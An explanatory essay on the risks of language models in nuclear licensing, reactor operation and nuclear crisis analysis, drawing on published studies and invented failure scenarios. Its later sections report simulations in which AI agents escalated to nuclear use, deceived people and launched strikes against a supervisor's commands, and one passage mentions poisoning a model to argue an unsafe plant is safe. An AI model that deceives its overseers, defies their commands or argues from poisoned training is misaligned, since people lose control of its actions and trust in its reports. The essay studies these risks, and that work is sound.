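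In *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, Mapes, Giraud and colleagues (2025) at Idaho National Laboratory show how a model can get a plant's design figures wrong. A power uprate is permission to run a plant at higher power. The team gave a small Microsoft model a search tool and 6,662 pages of documents relevant to the Farley plant in Alabama, then asked it questions that someone drafting an application would need answered. The model gave the design pressure of the containment building as 55 pounds per square inch, but the right figure was 54. The search tool had fetched a generic document for plants of that type, where 55 appeared in square brackets, probably as a placeholder for each plant to replace.

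An error of one pound would probably have done no harm, since the worst accident in the generic document reached only 44 pounds. But the error was in the unsafe direction, and nothing in the mechanism that produced it keeps such errors small. With a different wording, the model gave the right pressure but cited a table that did not contain it, which should worry developers who rely on citations to keep a tool's answers accurate. In another answer, the model expanded MSLB ("main steam line break") as "Minor Stationary Leak". Mapes and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate types of failure, so the cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, and the model was weak by current standards. Their expert reviewer still thought a language model could produce some of the technical information that an application needs.

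An easy safeguard is to ask a model the same question several times and distrust it when its answers differ. Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, tried this with an assistant built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They asked in three different wordings for the stiffness of Inconel 690, a nickel alloy used in reactors. The answers agreed closely, at 207 to 211 gigapascals, and were correct for room temperature. None of them covered the effect of temperature, although the stiffness falls to 125.5 gigapascals at about 1,090 °C.

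The assistant could supply the missing information, since it answered "temperature" when the team asked what mattered most in determining the alloy's stiffness. Repeating a question can expose a guess, because guesses vary, but it cannot expose something that every answer leaves out. Omissions are also the hardest errors for a human reader to see, because the text contains no wrong sentence to notice.

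### From a missing sentence to a flooded plant

This scenario is invented. A company has run a small water-cooled reactor at a government site in the desert and now wants to sell the design. The first customer's site is beside a river. The company uses a language model to convert the government safety analysis into an NRC application and to list the differences between the two sites.

The model writes a sound chapter on river flooding, with a predicted flood height and a wall designed for it. It also carries over the chapter on backup power from the desert site, which treats two diesel generators in neighbouring basement rooms as independent. That was reasonable in the desert, but beside a river one flood could stop both. Each chapter agrees with its sources and cites them properly, but no sentence connects the flood risk to the generators, so the design lacks the watertight doors that this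 connection would have led to.

The company's engineers check the draft against the source documents, and everything matches. An engineer writing the power chapter from scratch would have had to ask what could disable both generators at once. Nobody at the company has asked, because they started with a finished chapter.

A reviewer at the NRC has a fixed deadline and fewer colleagues than two years ago. Software compares the application with the agency's guidance and reports that every required topic is present. The reviewer asks for more detail on the flood wall, gets a good answer and accepts the rest of the application.

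The plant then runs for decades with an undetected error. If a flood overtops the wall once in 1,000 years on average, the chance of it happening during a plant's 60-year life is about 6%, so most plants with this flaw would close without anyone discovering it. At this plant, a storm brings down the power lines, the river comes over the wall and water fills both generator rooms.

Human engineers have made a similar mistake. In December 1999 a storm drove water over the dykes at the Blayais plant in France. The designers had allowed for a high tide and a storm surge, but not for the waves on top of them. The water spread through underground passages and disabled several safety pumps. The operators kept the reactors cool with the equipment that still worked.

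Several barriers would also remain in the invented plant. The control rods drop into the core when the power fails, which stops the chain reaction. The fuel still gives off heat, at roughly 6% of full power just after shutdown and less than 1% a day later. The water already in the reactor absorbs some of it, and many newer designs circulate water by gravity and convection instead of pumps. Since Fukushima, US plants have kept portable pumps and generators that a crew can connect. If all this fails and the fuel melts, the steel vessel and the containment building still stand between the molten fuel and the public. Containment sprays hold the pressure down by condensing steam, but they would help less here because they usually need power and the flood has cut it off.

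For a release on the scale of Fukushima, the gravity-driven cooling must fail or be absent, the crew must connect the portable pumps too late, and the containment must leak or burst. Each of these is unlikely alone, but a combined failure becomes more likely if the same model wrote the emergency procedures from the same converted analysis and placed the pumps' connection points in the flooded basement. A small reactor holds less fuel than those at Fukushima, which limits the harm at any one site. If the company had sold the design to twenty riverside customers, all twenty would have the flaw. After the first accident, the other nineteen could fit flood doors.

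### The argument of "Fission for Algorithms"

Guerra and Khlaaf think that language models should not write licensing documents at all. Part of their argument is about the purpose of licensing. If the documents exist to make operators understand their hazards, a model that produces them without giving operators that understanding defeats the purpose, even if it never makes a mistake.

This argument assumes that people gain the understanding by doing the writing. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, distinguishes between engineers producing good safety cases because they struggle with them and producing good ones in spite of the struggle. If the struggle helps, a tool that removes it also removes the benefit. If it doesn't, the tool removes drudgery and leaves engineers more time to think. Each is probably true of some tasks. Engineers benefit from working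 out what could stop two generators, but they lose nothing if a tool renumbers 300 cross-references.

Guerra and Khlaaf then argue that AI companies misunderstand the work. They cite a Microsoft proposal in which a user asks a model to describe a diagram from a plant's renewal application. They point out that anyone qualified to work on the application could read the diagram. The example shows that a salesperson chose a poor demonstration, but it is weaker evidence of how licensing engineers would use the tool.

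Guerra and Khlaaf's next premise is that models make too many errors. They cite a test of short factual questions on which GPT-4o and a Claude model both scored below 50%, and a medical study in which small changes in wording cut accuracy by up to 38%. They compare these results with the 95–99% reliability expected of nuclear systems.

That evidence is out of date. The factual test came out in 2024, and its makers deliberately picked questions that GPT-4 got wrong. The models also had to answer from memory, whereas a licensing tool looks things up. The reactor exams that Hwang and colleagues used in 2026 are a closer guide. Even with extra training and a search tool, their small model passed only just over half of them. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than any of the models tested, although a high score on general questions would not prove that they handle a plant's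 documents well.

The comparison with safety systems has a deeper flaw, because the two percentages measure different things. A pump's reliability is how often it starts when needed, while a model's accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly before anyone checks the answers. A wrong answer in a draft harms no one if a reviewer corrects it, but 99% would be a poor score for a long document. If 208 pages contain 2,000 checkable statements, 99% accuracy leaves 20 wrong. The useful comparison is between the serious errors left in a model's document and those left in a team's after the same review, which nobody has published for a reactor licence.

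Guerra and Khlaaf's last premise is that subtle mistakes in convincing text are hard to catch, and that automation bias makes reviewers more likely to trust the text. A review thorough enough to overcome this might take longer than writing the document by hand. In support, they cite an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without. The experiment used tools from early 2025, and programming is a different job from writing safety cases, so it shows only that such a slowdown can happen. The concern about reviewers does not depend on this result. Managers who have already promised the time savings to investors will be tempted to cut review time before anything else.

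The report also warns of spying and sabotage. Developers want real plant data to improve their models, and much of what helps someone build a power reactor would also help them build a weapon. An AI company holding such data would become a target for spies, and outsiders might be able to extract some of it from the model. An attacker could also poison a model so that it argues that an unsafe plant is safe. The Gordian trial avoided the secrecy problem by using open documents, but production use would require a secure system.

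### What the NASA review found

NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence that language models can write safety cases and found very little. Their paper, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 14 works. Some proposed that models write parts of the argument, and others that models look for "defeaters" (reasons an argument might be wrong) or translate arguments into a formal notation. Only eight of the 14 described a test of whether the idea worked.

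Four works quizzed models on the notation that engineers use for safety arguments. Graydon and Lehman were unimpressed, since the answers are in online manuals and knowing a notation is very different from knowing whether an aircraft is safe. Six works tested whether a model could reproduce something that people had already written. In one of these, a model looked for defeaters (reasons for doubt) to 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had listed.

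The examples in such tests were older than the models, so the models may have seen them in training. The examples were also small academic exercises that left out most of what a real certification involves. Scoring a model against a human list gives it no credit for valid objections that people missed. Graydon and Lehman concluded that there was no evidence of an ability that would carry over to full safety arguments in any field.

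Graydon and Lehman did not run any models themselves, and the works they reviewed date from early 2025 or before. They found that nobody had shown the method to work, which is weaker than showing that it fails. Two omissions in the 14 works matter more today. None measured how well people supervise a model that drafts safety arguments, and none compared the full cost with that of other methods. Graydon and Lehman suggest that if models have learned common patterns of objection, engineers could write those patterns down and use them as a checklist, which would be a cheap alternative. A better model would not settle either the supervision question or the cost question. Someone would have to give teams of engineers the same plant to analyse, with and without the tool, and count the deliberately added hazards that each team missed.

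### What developers and regulators reply

Developers and regulators say that experts will still do the thinking. The Department of Energy sums up its approach as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate", and the NRC's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, told the agency's September 2026 workshop that AI should let experts spend more time using their expertise. On this view, much of licensing is paperwork. The Department describes repeated rounds of manual review and small clerical corrections that can take years, and cites a study that found AI could halve both drafting and review time.

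They also argue that the tool can catch what people miss. Gordian flagged missing and inconsistent information in its source documents, and a Department spokesperson told Nuclear News that this could surface problems that might survive many rounds of human review. A model that compares every chapter with every other chapter might well have noticed the two generators in the basement. Two engineers in different departments might have missed them because they had never read each other's work. The spokesperson blamed the gaps in Gordian's own output on the preliminary documents it had to work from. That is a fair explanation, but an applicant in a hurry will also have preliminary documents, so the same kind of gaps could appear in its safety case.

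The reply largely succeeds for the trial as the Department ran it. Experts had done the original analysis, so they already had the understanding that Guerra and Khlaaf want to protect, and Gordian changed only the format. But the Department also envisages using the same design to generate preliminary safety analyses, which experts wrote for the trial. The model would then be doing the reasoning that licensing is supposed to make people do.

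The planned checks are also partly automated. The Department intends to have a "reviewing agent" compare AI-written documents with NRC guidance and to develop a scheme for scoring confidence in Gordian's output. *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, a post on the blog fissionstack, argues that this is probably fine in Gordian's case but objects that no formal record shows which version of which system wrote a given section, or whether its settings have changed since. Nuclear plants must account for their radioactive material and stop work if they lose track of it. The post proposes similar accounting for AI systems. Such records would not prevent the first error, but if one plant's analysis turned out to be wrong, the regulator could use them to identify which other plants to inspect.

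Records cannot show whether the operator understands the plant, so the NRC could question the applicant's engineers in person, without the tool, about why the design is safe and what would make it unsafe. An engineer who had worked through the backup power system could answer without looking it up, unlike one who had only approved the chapter.

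## What could follow if models advise or run a reactor control room?

A mistake in a reactor control room can wreck the plant within hours, and the crew has to find it while alarms are sounding, whereas a mistake in the licensing documents can stay hidden for decades. No commercial operator appears to let a language model control a reactor, but US plants have begun to use them for advice, and official plans in the United States and China go much further.

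### From search tool to operator

In August 2026 the start-up Atomic Canyon made its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), built with three industry bodies, available to the whole US reactor fleet. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes NIVA's two tools. One uses regulations and technical guidance to answer plain-language questions, and the other finds records of past events at nuclear plants. Early users in a six-month pilot included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors. Another company, Nuclearn, has more than 65 US partners for products that search plant records and help with paperwork.

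IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that most of the 94 US reactors had accepted an offer of AI. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the magazine's assurance that the NIVA and Nuclearn models "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

Atomic Canyon planned to start piloting NIVA's next tool, a troubleshooting assistant, before the end of 2026. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it will suggest what might have failed in a piece of equipment and guide staff through the problem step by step, with citations to check before they touch anything. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) lists the tool's purpose as "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions". An engineer who follows such a plan changes the plant, so the model can affect equipment it isn't connected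 to.

In December 2025 Rian Bahran, the US Department of Energy's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, spoke at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium in Vienna. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that Bahran showed a slide predicting less than 5% "human intervention during normal operations". The figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to hours, decisions or control actions. It also covers only normal operation, when a reactor needs little intervention anyway.

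Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory, is meant to apply some of this to a physical reactor. In January 2026 the laboratory's director, John Wagner, told a House committee that AI systems would design, analyse, manufacture and operate the reactor "with minimal human intervention", according to Power Magazine's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*. By July the laboratory was using softer wording. Its *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026) announced $60 million for the project over three years and promised "human-in-the-loop workflows". The team has already shown that AI can control a simulated small reactor, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

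The Chinese Academy of Sciences presented its own plan, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES), in July 2026. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) describes its five layers of AI: shared data, models of the physics, control of the equipment, coordination of agents, and "continuous evolution". Continuous evolution will be awkward to license because a regulator approves a system as it stands on a particular day. The reactor itself may tolerate errors better than most, because its fuel cannot sustain a chain reaction without a particle beam, so switching off the beam stops the reaction.

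People closer to commercial plants expect AI to do less. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, thinks AI will not make operating decisions in the short or long term, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026). A nuclear engineering professor in the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) likewise says the industry will not let AI "take control". They may well be right about existing plants, whose owners would bear the cost of an accident. But a government can pay for a demonstration reactor without persuading any utility to take that risk.

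### How a reactor survives a bad decision

Designers assume that operators will make mistakes, so they keep a reactor's protection system separate from the controls that the crew uses every day. A typical system has four independent sensors for each important measurement, such as power or coolant pressure. If any two of the four readings pass a fixed limit, the system cuts the current to the magnets that hold up the control rods. The rods then fall into the core within a few seconds, without anyone having to work out what went wrong.

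Other automatic systems remove the heat that the fuel still gives off after shutdown. They start emergency pumps when the pressure drops or the normal water supply fails. The containment structure is the last barrier against a release of radioactive material.

The crew cannot easily stop the control rods from falling, but it can turn off the emergency pumps. It has to be able to, because pumps left running too long can overfill the reactor's cooling system and damage valves and pipes. Cooling is therefore the defence that a crew acting on a mistaken belief can most easily disable.

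### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island lost the pumps that supplied water to its steam generators. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the protection system shut the reactor down within about ten seconds. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out to show that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had shut.

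About two minutes into the accident, the emergency pumps started automatically and began replacing the lost water. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the coolant under pressure. Steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank, which their training had warned them never to let fill completely. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the pumps, while water continued to pour out through the stuck valve. More than two hours passed before a newly arrived supervisor had them close a second valve behind the stuck one, and about half the core melted.

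The pumps had worked, but the crew throttled them because they had misdiagnosed the problem. The containment building held even when hydrogen from the damaged fuel burned inside it about ten hours into the accident. Little radioactive material escaped, and most studies have found no effect on the health of people nearby.

Afterwards the NRC had plants rewrite their emergency procedures. Crews now respond to symptoms, such as coolant close to its boiling point, without first having to identify the accident. This approach is probably the most important safeguard against bad advice leading to a meltdown.

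### A confident wrong diagnosis

This invented scenario assumes that a plant's control room has a language model assistant with access to live readings. A storm disturbs the grid and the reactor shuts down. Soon afterwards a crack opens at the top of the pressuriser. The water level reads high and the pressure reads low, as they did at Three Mile Island.

The plant replaced several faulty pressure sensors the year before, so its maintenance records describe many false low readings. The assistant finds these records, diagnoses another failed sensor, and cites four genuine work orders. It recommends cutting back the emergency pumps to keep the pressuriser from overfilling.

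The emergency procedure forbids stopping the pumps unless the coolant is well below its boiling point, and the control room display shows that it is not. But the boiling point depends on the pressure, so the display relies on the sensors that the assistant has just blamed. A crew that believed the diagnosis would therefore have reason to distrust the best evidence against it. A careful crew would compare the separate pressure sensors, find that they agree, and notice water collecting on the containment floor. It would leave the pumps running, and the plant would face an expensive repair.

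Suppose the crew accepts the diagnosis, because it is three in the morning and the assistant has been right for two years. Engineers arrive at the plant's emergency centre within an hour to check the crew's understanding of events. If they ask the same assistant, they will probably get the same answer with the same four work orders. The water level falls below the top of the fuel, and part of the core melts. Containment is intact, so the outcome resembles Three Mile Island, with a ruined reactor and a small radioactive release.

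NIVA's present tools would hardly be used in the first minutes of an emergency, when nobody searches an archive. They could do harm earlier, through maintenance. At Three Mile Island, two valves in the emergency water supply to the steam generators were closed when the accident began, apparently since a test two days before, and the crew took eight minutes to discover this. Wrong advice about whether to leave a valve open or closed after a repair could create the same hidden error. Nuclearn's tools already help with this kind of equipment. Energy Daily reports the company's claim that its Gamma2 model solved a long-standing problem with an auxiliary feedwater pump at a Texas plant in under four hours. Such pumps supply the steam generators when the main pumps stop. The model did not operate any controls, but its advice concerned a pump that the plant would need in an emergency.

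### Commands that are safe only some of the time

At Chernobyl in 1986, the emergency shutdown made matters worse, though it would have stopped the reactor safely on almost any other day. Operators had withdrawn nearly all the control rods. The rods had graphite sections at the bottom, which briefly raised the power in the lower part of the core as the rods went in together.

An agent that controls machinery will often face commands whose safety depends on the state of the plant. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, tested whether language models can handle such commands. They used 15 pairs of cases from a filling station, a mixing tank and a machine with a safety door. Both cases in a pair had the same command, but the state of the machine made it safe in one and unsafe in the other. For example, "Switch the heater on" was acceptable with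 the tank at 40 °C but not at 92 °C. A model scored on a pair only if it allowed the command in the safe case and refused it in the unsafe one.

Without the machine's state, the two prompts in each pair were identical, so none of the four models could reliably tell the cases apart, even when given the safety rules. One model from the developer Mistral allowed every command and a larger one refused every command. The larger model got 66% of the individual cases right and the smaller one 34%, but only because about two-thirds of the cases were unsafe, and neither model got a single pair right.

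With the state added, the four models solved 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs. The model that solved none still refused 94% of the commands, whatever the readings were. When Taukoor and colleagues swapped the readings within each pair, the two best models reversed their answers correctly in 14 and 11 pairs, so they were responding to the values and not just to the extra text.

All four were small open models, and a leading model of late 2026 would probably do better with the same readings. The readings were complete, current and clearly labelled, which made them easier to use than those of a real plant. Nobody executed the commands, and the team wrote most of the safety rules. The result for models that weren't given the machine's state is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on how capable the model is. A better model might ask for the missing reading, but the test accepted only "allow" or "deny".

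General-purpose content filters would not solve this problem. One filter, Llama Guard, flagged none of 28 commands that were dangerous only because of the machine's state. A sentence about mixer speed does not look harmful in itself. An ordinary program that applied the safety rules to the readings got all 15 pairs right, as it was bound to, because the same rules had supplied the correct answers.

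In an invented nuclear version, the command is to start a coolant pump. The reactor is shut down for maintenance with all its control rods in the core. The coolant contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps prevent a chain reaction. While the pump is off, a leaking valve lets pure water collect in the pipe beside it. An agent that has safely started this pump dozens of times has instructions to restore normal circulation. It checks the pump's temperature and oil pressure, which are normal, but the only boron sensor is on a different pipe.

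The pump pushes the pure water into the core, which could restart the chain reaction. Automatic shutdown can't help because the control rods are already in. The damage is limited because the pure water mixes with the rest of the coolant on the way, and because in most reactors a power surge heats the fuel, which damps the reaction. The most likely bad outcome is damaged fuel inside an intact vessel. A simple interlock could prevent even that by blocking the start command until someone has measured the boron in that pipe.

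### A small language model at the control rods

In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to move control rods, though only in a simulator. They started from a model with 360 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and gave it the reactor's present power and a target. The model output six numbers, which set the position, start time and speed of each of two groups of rods. KOMODO, a simulator of a pressurised-water reactor, then carried out the command and calculated the final power.

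Training on more examples made the model much more accurate. In 2,000 test runs, a model trained on 1,000 examples came within 5% of the target power 36.9% of the time. With 100,000 examples, it did so 97.4% of the time and never missed by more than 10%. Nearly all the remaining misses came when the model moved both groups of rods at once. It did this in 75 runs and got 23 of them right. Lee and colleagues also report a worst error of under 2%, which cannot be correct if 2.6% of runs missed by more than 5%.

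A simple formula with one setting succeeded in 40.7% of runs, and a version with six settings in 75.8%. Both are weak baselines, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, so the results do not show that a language model controls a reactor better than the best existing methods. If an operator changed the power once a day, a 2.6% failure rate would mean nine or ten missed targets a year. Missing a power target by 6% could trigger an automatic shutdown, but it is not itself an accident.

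The simulator result supports only the conclusion that a small language model can learn how rod movements affect final power under fixed, normal conditions. The model gave one command and received no readings while the power changed. The score depended only on the final power, so it would not have penalised a run that overshot dangerously before settling there. Lee and colleagues did not test faulty sensors or abnormal operation, and they present the model as one component to place behind independent checks.

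The main test also began every run with the rods in the same positions. The team had to add the rod positions to the model's input and retrain it to handle a second starting arrangement. The retrained model came within 5% of the target in 90.3% of runs from the new arrangement, with a worst miss of 21.2%. A real core's response depends on many more conditions, including fuel age and recent power history, and a model would need all the relevant ones as input.

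### The case for letting models help

People made the decisive mistake at Three Mile Island, and a good assistant might have prevented it. Eighteen months earlier, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes, so the core was unharmed. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send out clearer instructions, but the warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island. NIVA's second tool is meant to find records like this one. Atomic Canyon installed an earlier system at the Diablo Canyon plant in California to cut document searches from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM.

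Software could also detect faults before they become emergencies. Bahran told the Vienna symposium that AI would compare a plant's readings with a detailed simulation, spot small deviations and recommend early action. Argonne National Laboratory has built such a tool, PRO-AID. According to Human Progress, it combines automated reasoning about faults with a language model that explains to staff what seems wrong. This division is sensible because engineers can test the reasoning separately from the explanations, though the language model could still describe a correct diagnosis badly.

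The shortage of staff strengthens the argument, because many experienced nuclear workers are close to retirement just as power companies want to extend the lives of old reactors and build new ones. Lauderdale told Axios, in *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, that the industry could not meet its goals without generative AI, and that the technology was meant to help workers do more, never to replace them. But in Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*, an Argonne engineer says that if machines take over lower-level tasks, "when someone retires, you don't need to replace him or her". Nuclearn's Brad Fox told Appleyard that many sites employ 700 to 800 people or more per reactor, about twice what early designers imagined, and blamed paperwork for the excess.

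These benefits are plausible, and most of them need only a model that retrieves records or explains faults. They are a weaker argument for letting a model control pumps and rods, because conventional automation already does part of that job and engineers can test it more thoroughly. Sofia Guerra, who attended Bahran's talk, told 404 Media that small AI errors could cascade into serious accidents, or that people could lose the know-how to step in. The danger of cascading errors grows with the model's authority, but people can lose that know-how even if the model only gives advice.

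### What else has to fail

Few of the errors described above would harm the public without a further failure.

| Outcome | What the model does | What else must go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdown | Sends a bad command that pushes a reading past its limit | Nothing: the protection system has worked |
| Damaged equipment and months of lost output | Gives wrong repair advice or starts a machine in the wrong state | A person misses the error, or no interlock blocks it |
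| Melted core with little release, as at Three Mile Island | Leads the crew to stop emergency cooling, or stops it directly | Cooling stays off for an hour or more, and nobody corrects the diagnosis |
| Large release, as at Fukushima | Causes the same loss of cooling | Containment also leaks, bursts or has an open path to the outside |

The third outcome is the most serious one that bad advice could plausibly cause by itself, because the crew can switch off the pumps without any equipment failing. A large release also requires containment to fail, and a model that can only talk to the crew has few ways to cause that. An agent would have more ways if it could control the valves in the containment wall, change the limits at which the protection system acts, or switch off that system's sensors for testing. Keeping those functions on separate equipment that the agent cannot command would remove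 the most direct ways to cause the worst outcome.

Even with separate equipment, a common-cause failure could still occur if the same AI had helped to design the protection system. In Wagner's description of Prometheus, AI does the safety analysis as well as operating the reactor. If that analysis overlooked the pure water beside an idle pump, the designers would see no need for an interlock, the agent would have no rule against starting the pump, and the operators' training would not mention the danger. The agent could then start the pump while every defence was working as designed.

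## What could follow if models analyse nuclear threats or advise on nuclear weapons?

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, and an analyst had produced it with an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The chatbot did part of an analyst's job and could not give orders or operate equipment, but American forces nearly acted on its mistake.

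### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), the CNN article as reprinted by the blog nuclear-news, gives the sequence of events. US Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii, had intelligence about the ship's cargo list. An analyst asked a chatbot about it, and the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, a format that military officials trust, and circulated the report.

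All four of CNN's anonymous sources said that the military planned to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, learned how the analyst had made it and found the error. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

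CNN could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. It is also unclear why the officials looked again. If it was a routine check, the same check might stop the next false report, but if one officer happened to have doubts, the next one might get through. The command and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026) relayed CNN's account without confirming it separately, so the story rests on four unnamed people.

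The remark about starting a war is one person's opinion, and earlier incidents suggest it may be too strong. In 1993 US officials insisted that another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US forces followed it for weeks, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such cargo. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence officers mistook it for a Yugoslav military office. Neither incident led to fighting between the two countries, and both show that analysts can make this kind of mistake without AI.

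AI may still make such mistakes more common. One of CNN's sources said the hallucination was not an isolated case in the intelligence agencies. Different parts of the government use different tools, with no common standard for verifying their output. Some older officials told CNN that AI had put analysts under pressure to publish faster. Several sources thought young analysts were more likely to trust the tools uncritically, a form of automation bias.

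### From a false report to a war

A false report could lead to nuclear war even if no machine controlled a weapon. Suppose two nuclear-armed countries, A and B, are fighting a limited conventional war. Analysts in A use a language model to search satellite images and intercepted messages. The model finds trucks at one of B's missile bases and a message about "special cargo", and generates a report that B is fitting nuclear warheads to its missiles. The trucks are in fact carrying conventional warheads.

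How much A should trust the report depends on how rare nuclear convoys are. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 truck convoys in B carry nuclear warheads, and that the model flags 95% of those but also 1% of the others. It will flag 95 nuclear convoys and 999 harmless ones, so a flagged convoy has only a 9% chance of carrying warheads. If the model examines far more convoys than human analysts could, it will also raise far more false alarms, even if its error rate is no higher than theirs.

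If a second, independent source with the same error rates also flags the convoy, the chance rises to 90%. But if the second report only summarises the first, the chance is still 9%, even though A's files now contain two reports that agree. US intelligence agencies mistook repetition for confirmation before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they circulated about 100 reports from one informant, codenamed Curveball, whose claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories were false. Language models make repetition easier because they can rewrite a finding for several audiences in seconds. A second model searching the files may then count each version as new evidence.

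A false statement can also be hard to withdraw once senior officials have repeated it. In 2017 the White House and military leaders gave wrong information about where a US aircraft carrier was heading and failed for days to correct it. The Week's *This is how the whereabouts of a U.S. aircraft carrier* describes how the mistake put the US and Chinese governments into crisis mode.

In the invented crisis, A's leaders believe that B could launch within the hour. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. With so little time, leaders need evidence that does not depend on the first report. In November 1979, a training exercise made screens at US command centres display a huge Soviet attack. Officers checked the data from the warning satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.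 If one model had both controlled the screens and interpreted the satellite and radar data, the officers might have had no independent evidence to check.

As a precaution, A moves its nuclear missiles out of their bases. B's leaders can see the missiles moving but do not know about the false report, so they put their nuclear forces on alert. A's analysts detect the alert and take it as proof that the report was right. A then bombs the missile base with conventional weapons. B's leaders conclude that A is trying to destroy their nuclear forces, and must decide whether to use the rest before losing them.

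People could stop this sequence at several points. An analyst could ask what else the trucks might be carrying, the two leaders could speak by telephone, and either of them could choose to wait, as people did in past false alarms. But Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, points out that this record may mislead, because we have seen only crises that ended without nuclear use. It covers about 80 years and very few serious crises, so we cannot estimate from it how often restraint would fail.

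### Models as simulated leaders

Since real crises are rare, researchers have put language models into simulated ones. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran 14-day simulations in which eight agents each controlled an invented country. They tested five models, all now several generations old, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, from three starting scenarios. Most of the models escalated, some started arms races, and in rare cases an agent used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

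In 2025 Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations for the study *Nuclear Deployed*. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey of AI research, they found that agents could take catastrophic actions and deceive people on their own initiative, and that stronger reasoning often increased the risk. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that agents launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. The study is evidence that such behaviour is possible, but it does not measure how often it would occur in a real command post, and it concerns agents with the authority to act rather than advisers.

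Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other and against copies of themselves. In each game, two models led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The 21 games covered seven kinds of crisis, including a contest over resources and a fear of surprise attack, and lasted 329 turns in all. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the other side's move, announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

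Tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for the battlefield, were used in 95% of the games. In 76%, the crisis reached threats of strategic attack, meaning strikes on the enemy's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 twice chose a less extreme action that a rule simulating accidents then escalated to all-out war.

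Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 more likely to use nuclear weapons, which it did in 17% of its games without a time limit and in every game with one. Payne takes this as a warning that a model which looks restrained in one test may be dangerous in another. But the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, which may explain some of the difference.

The rules probably explain much of the escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. GPT-5.2 was cautious in the games without deadlines and lost all four of those it played against other models. A model that escalated may have worked out how to win the game. If so, its escalation is weak evidence of what it would advise when a nuclear exchange could destroy both sides.

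A much larger test removed this incentive. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models from US and Chinese developers what a country should do. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The team varied the country and wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers on escalation. Threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

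The two studies give very different pictures of similar models:

| Model family | Share of games with nuclear use (Payne) | Share of answers recommending nuclear use (Jensen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 86% (Sonnet 4) | 0% (Sonnet 4.5) |
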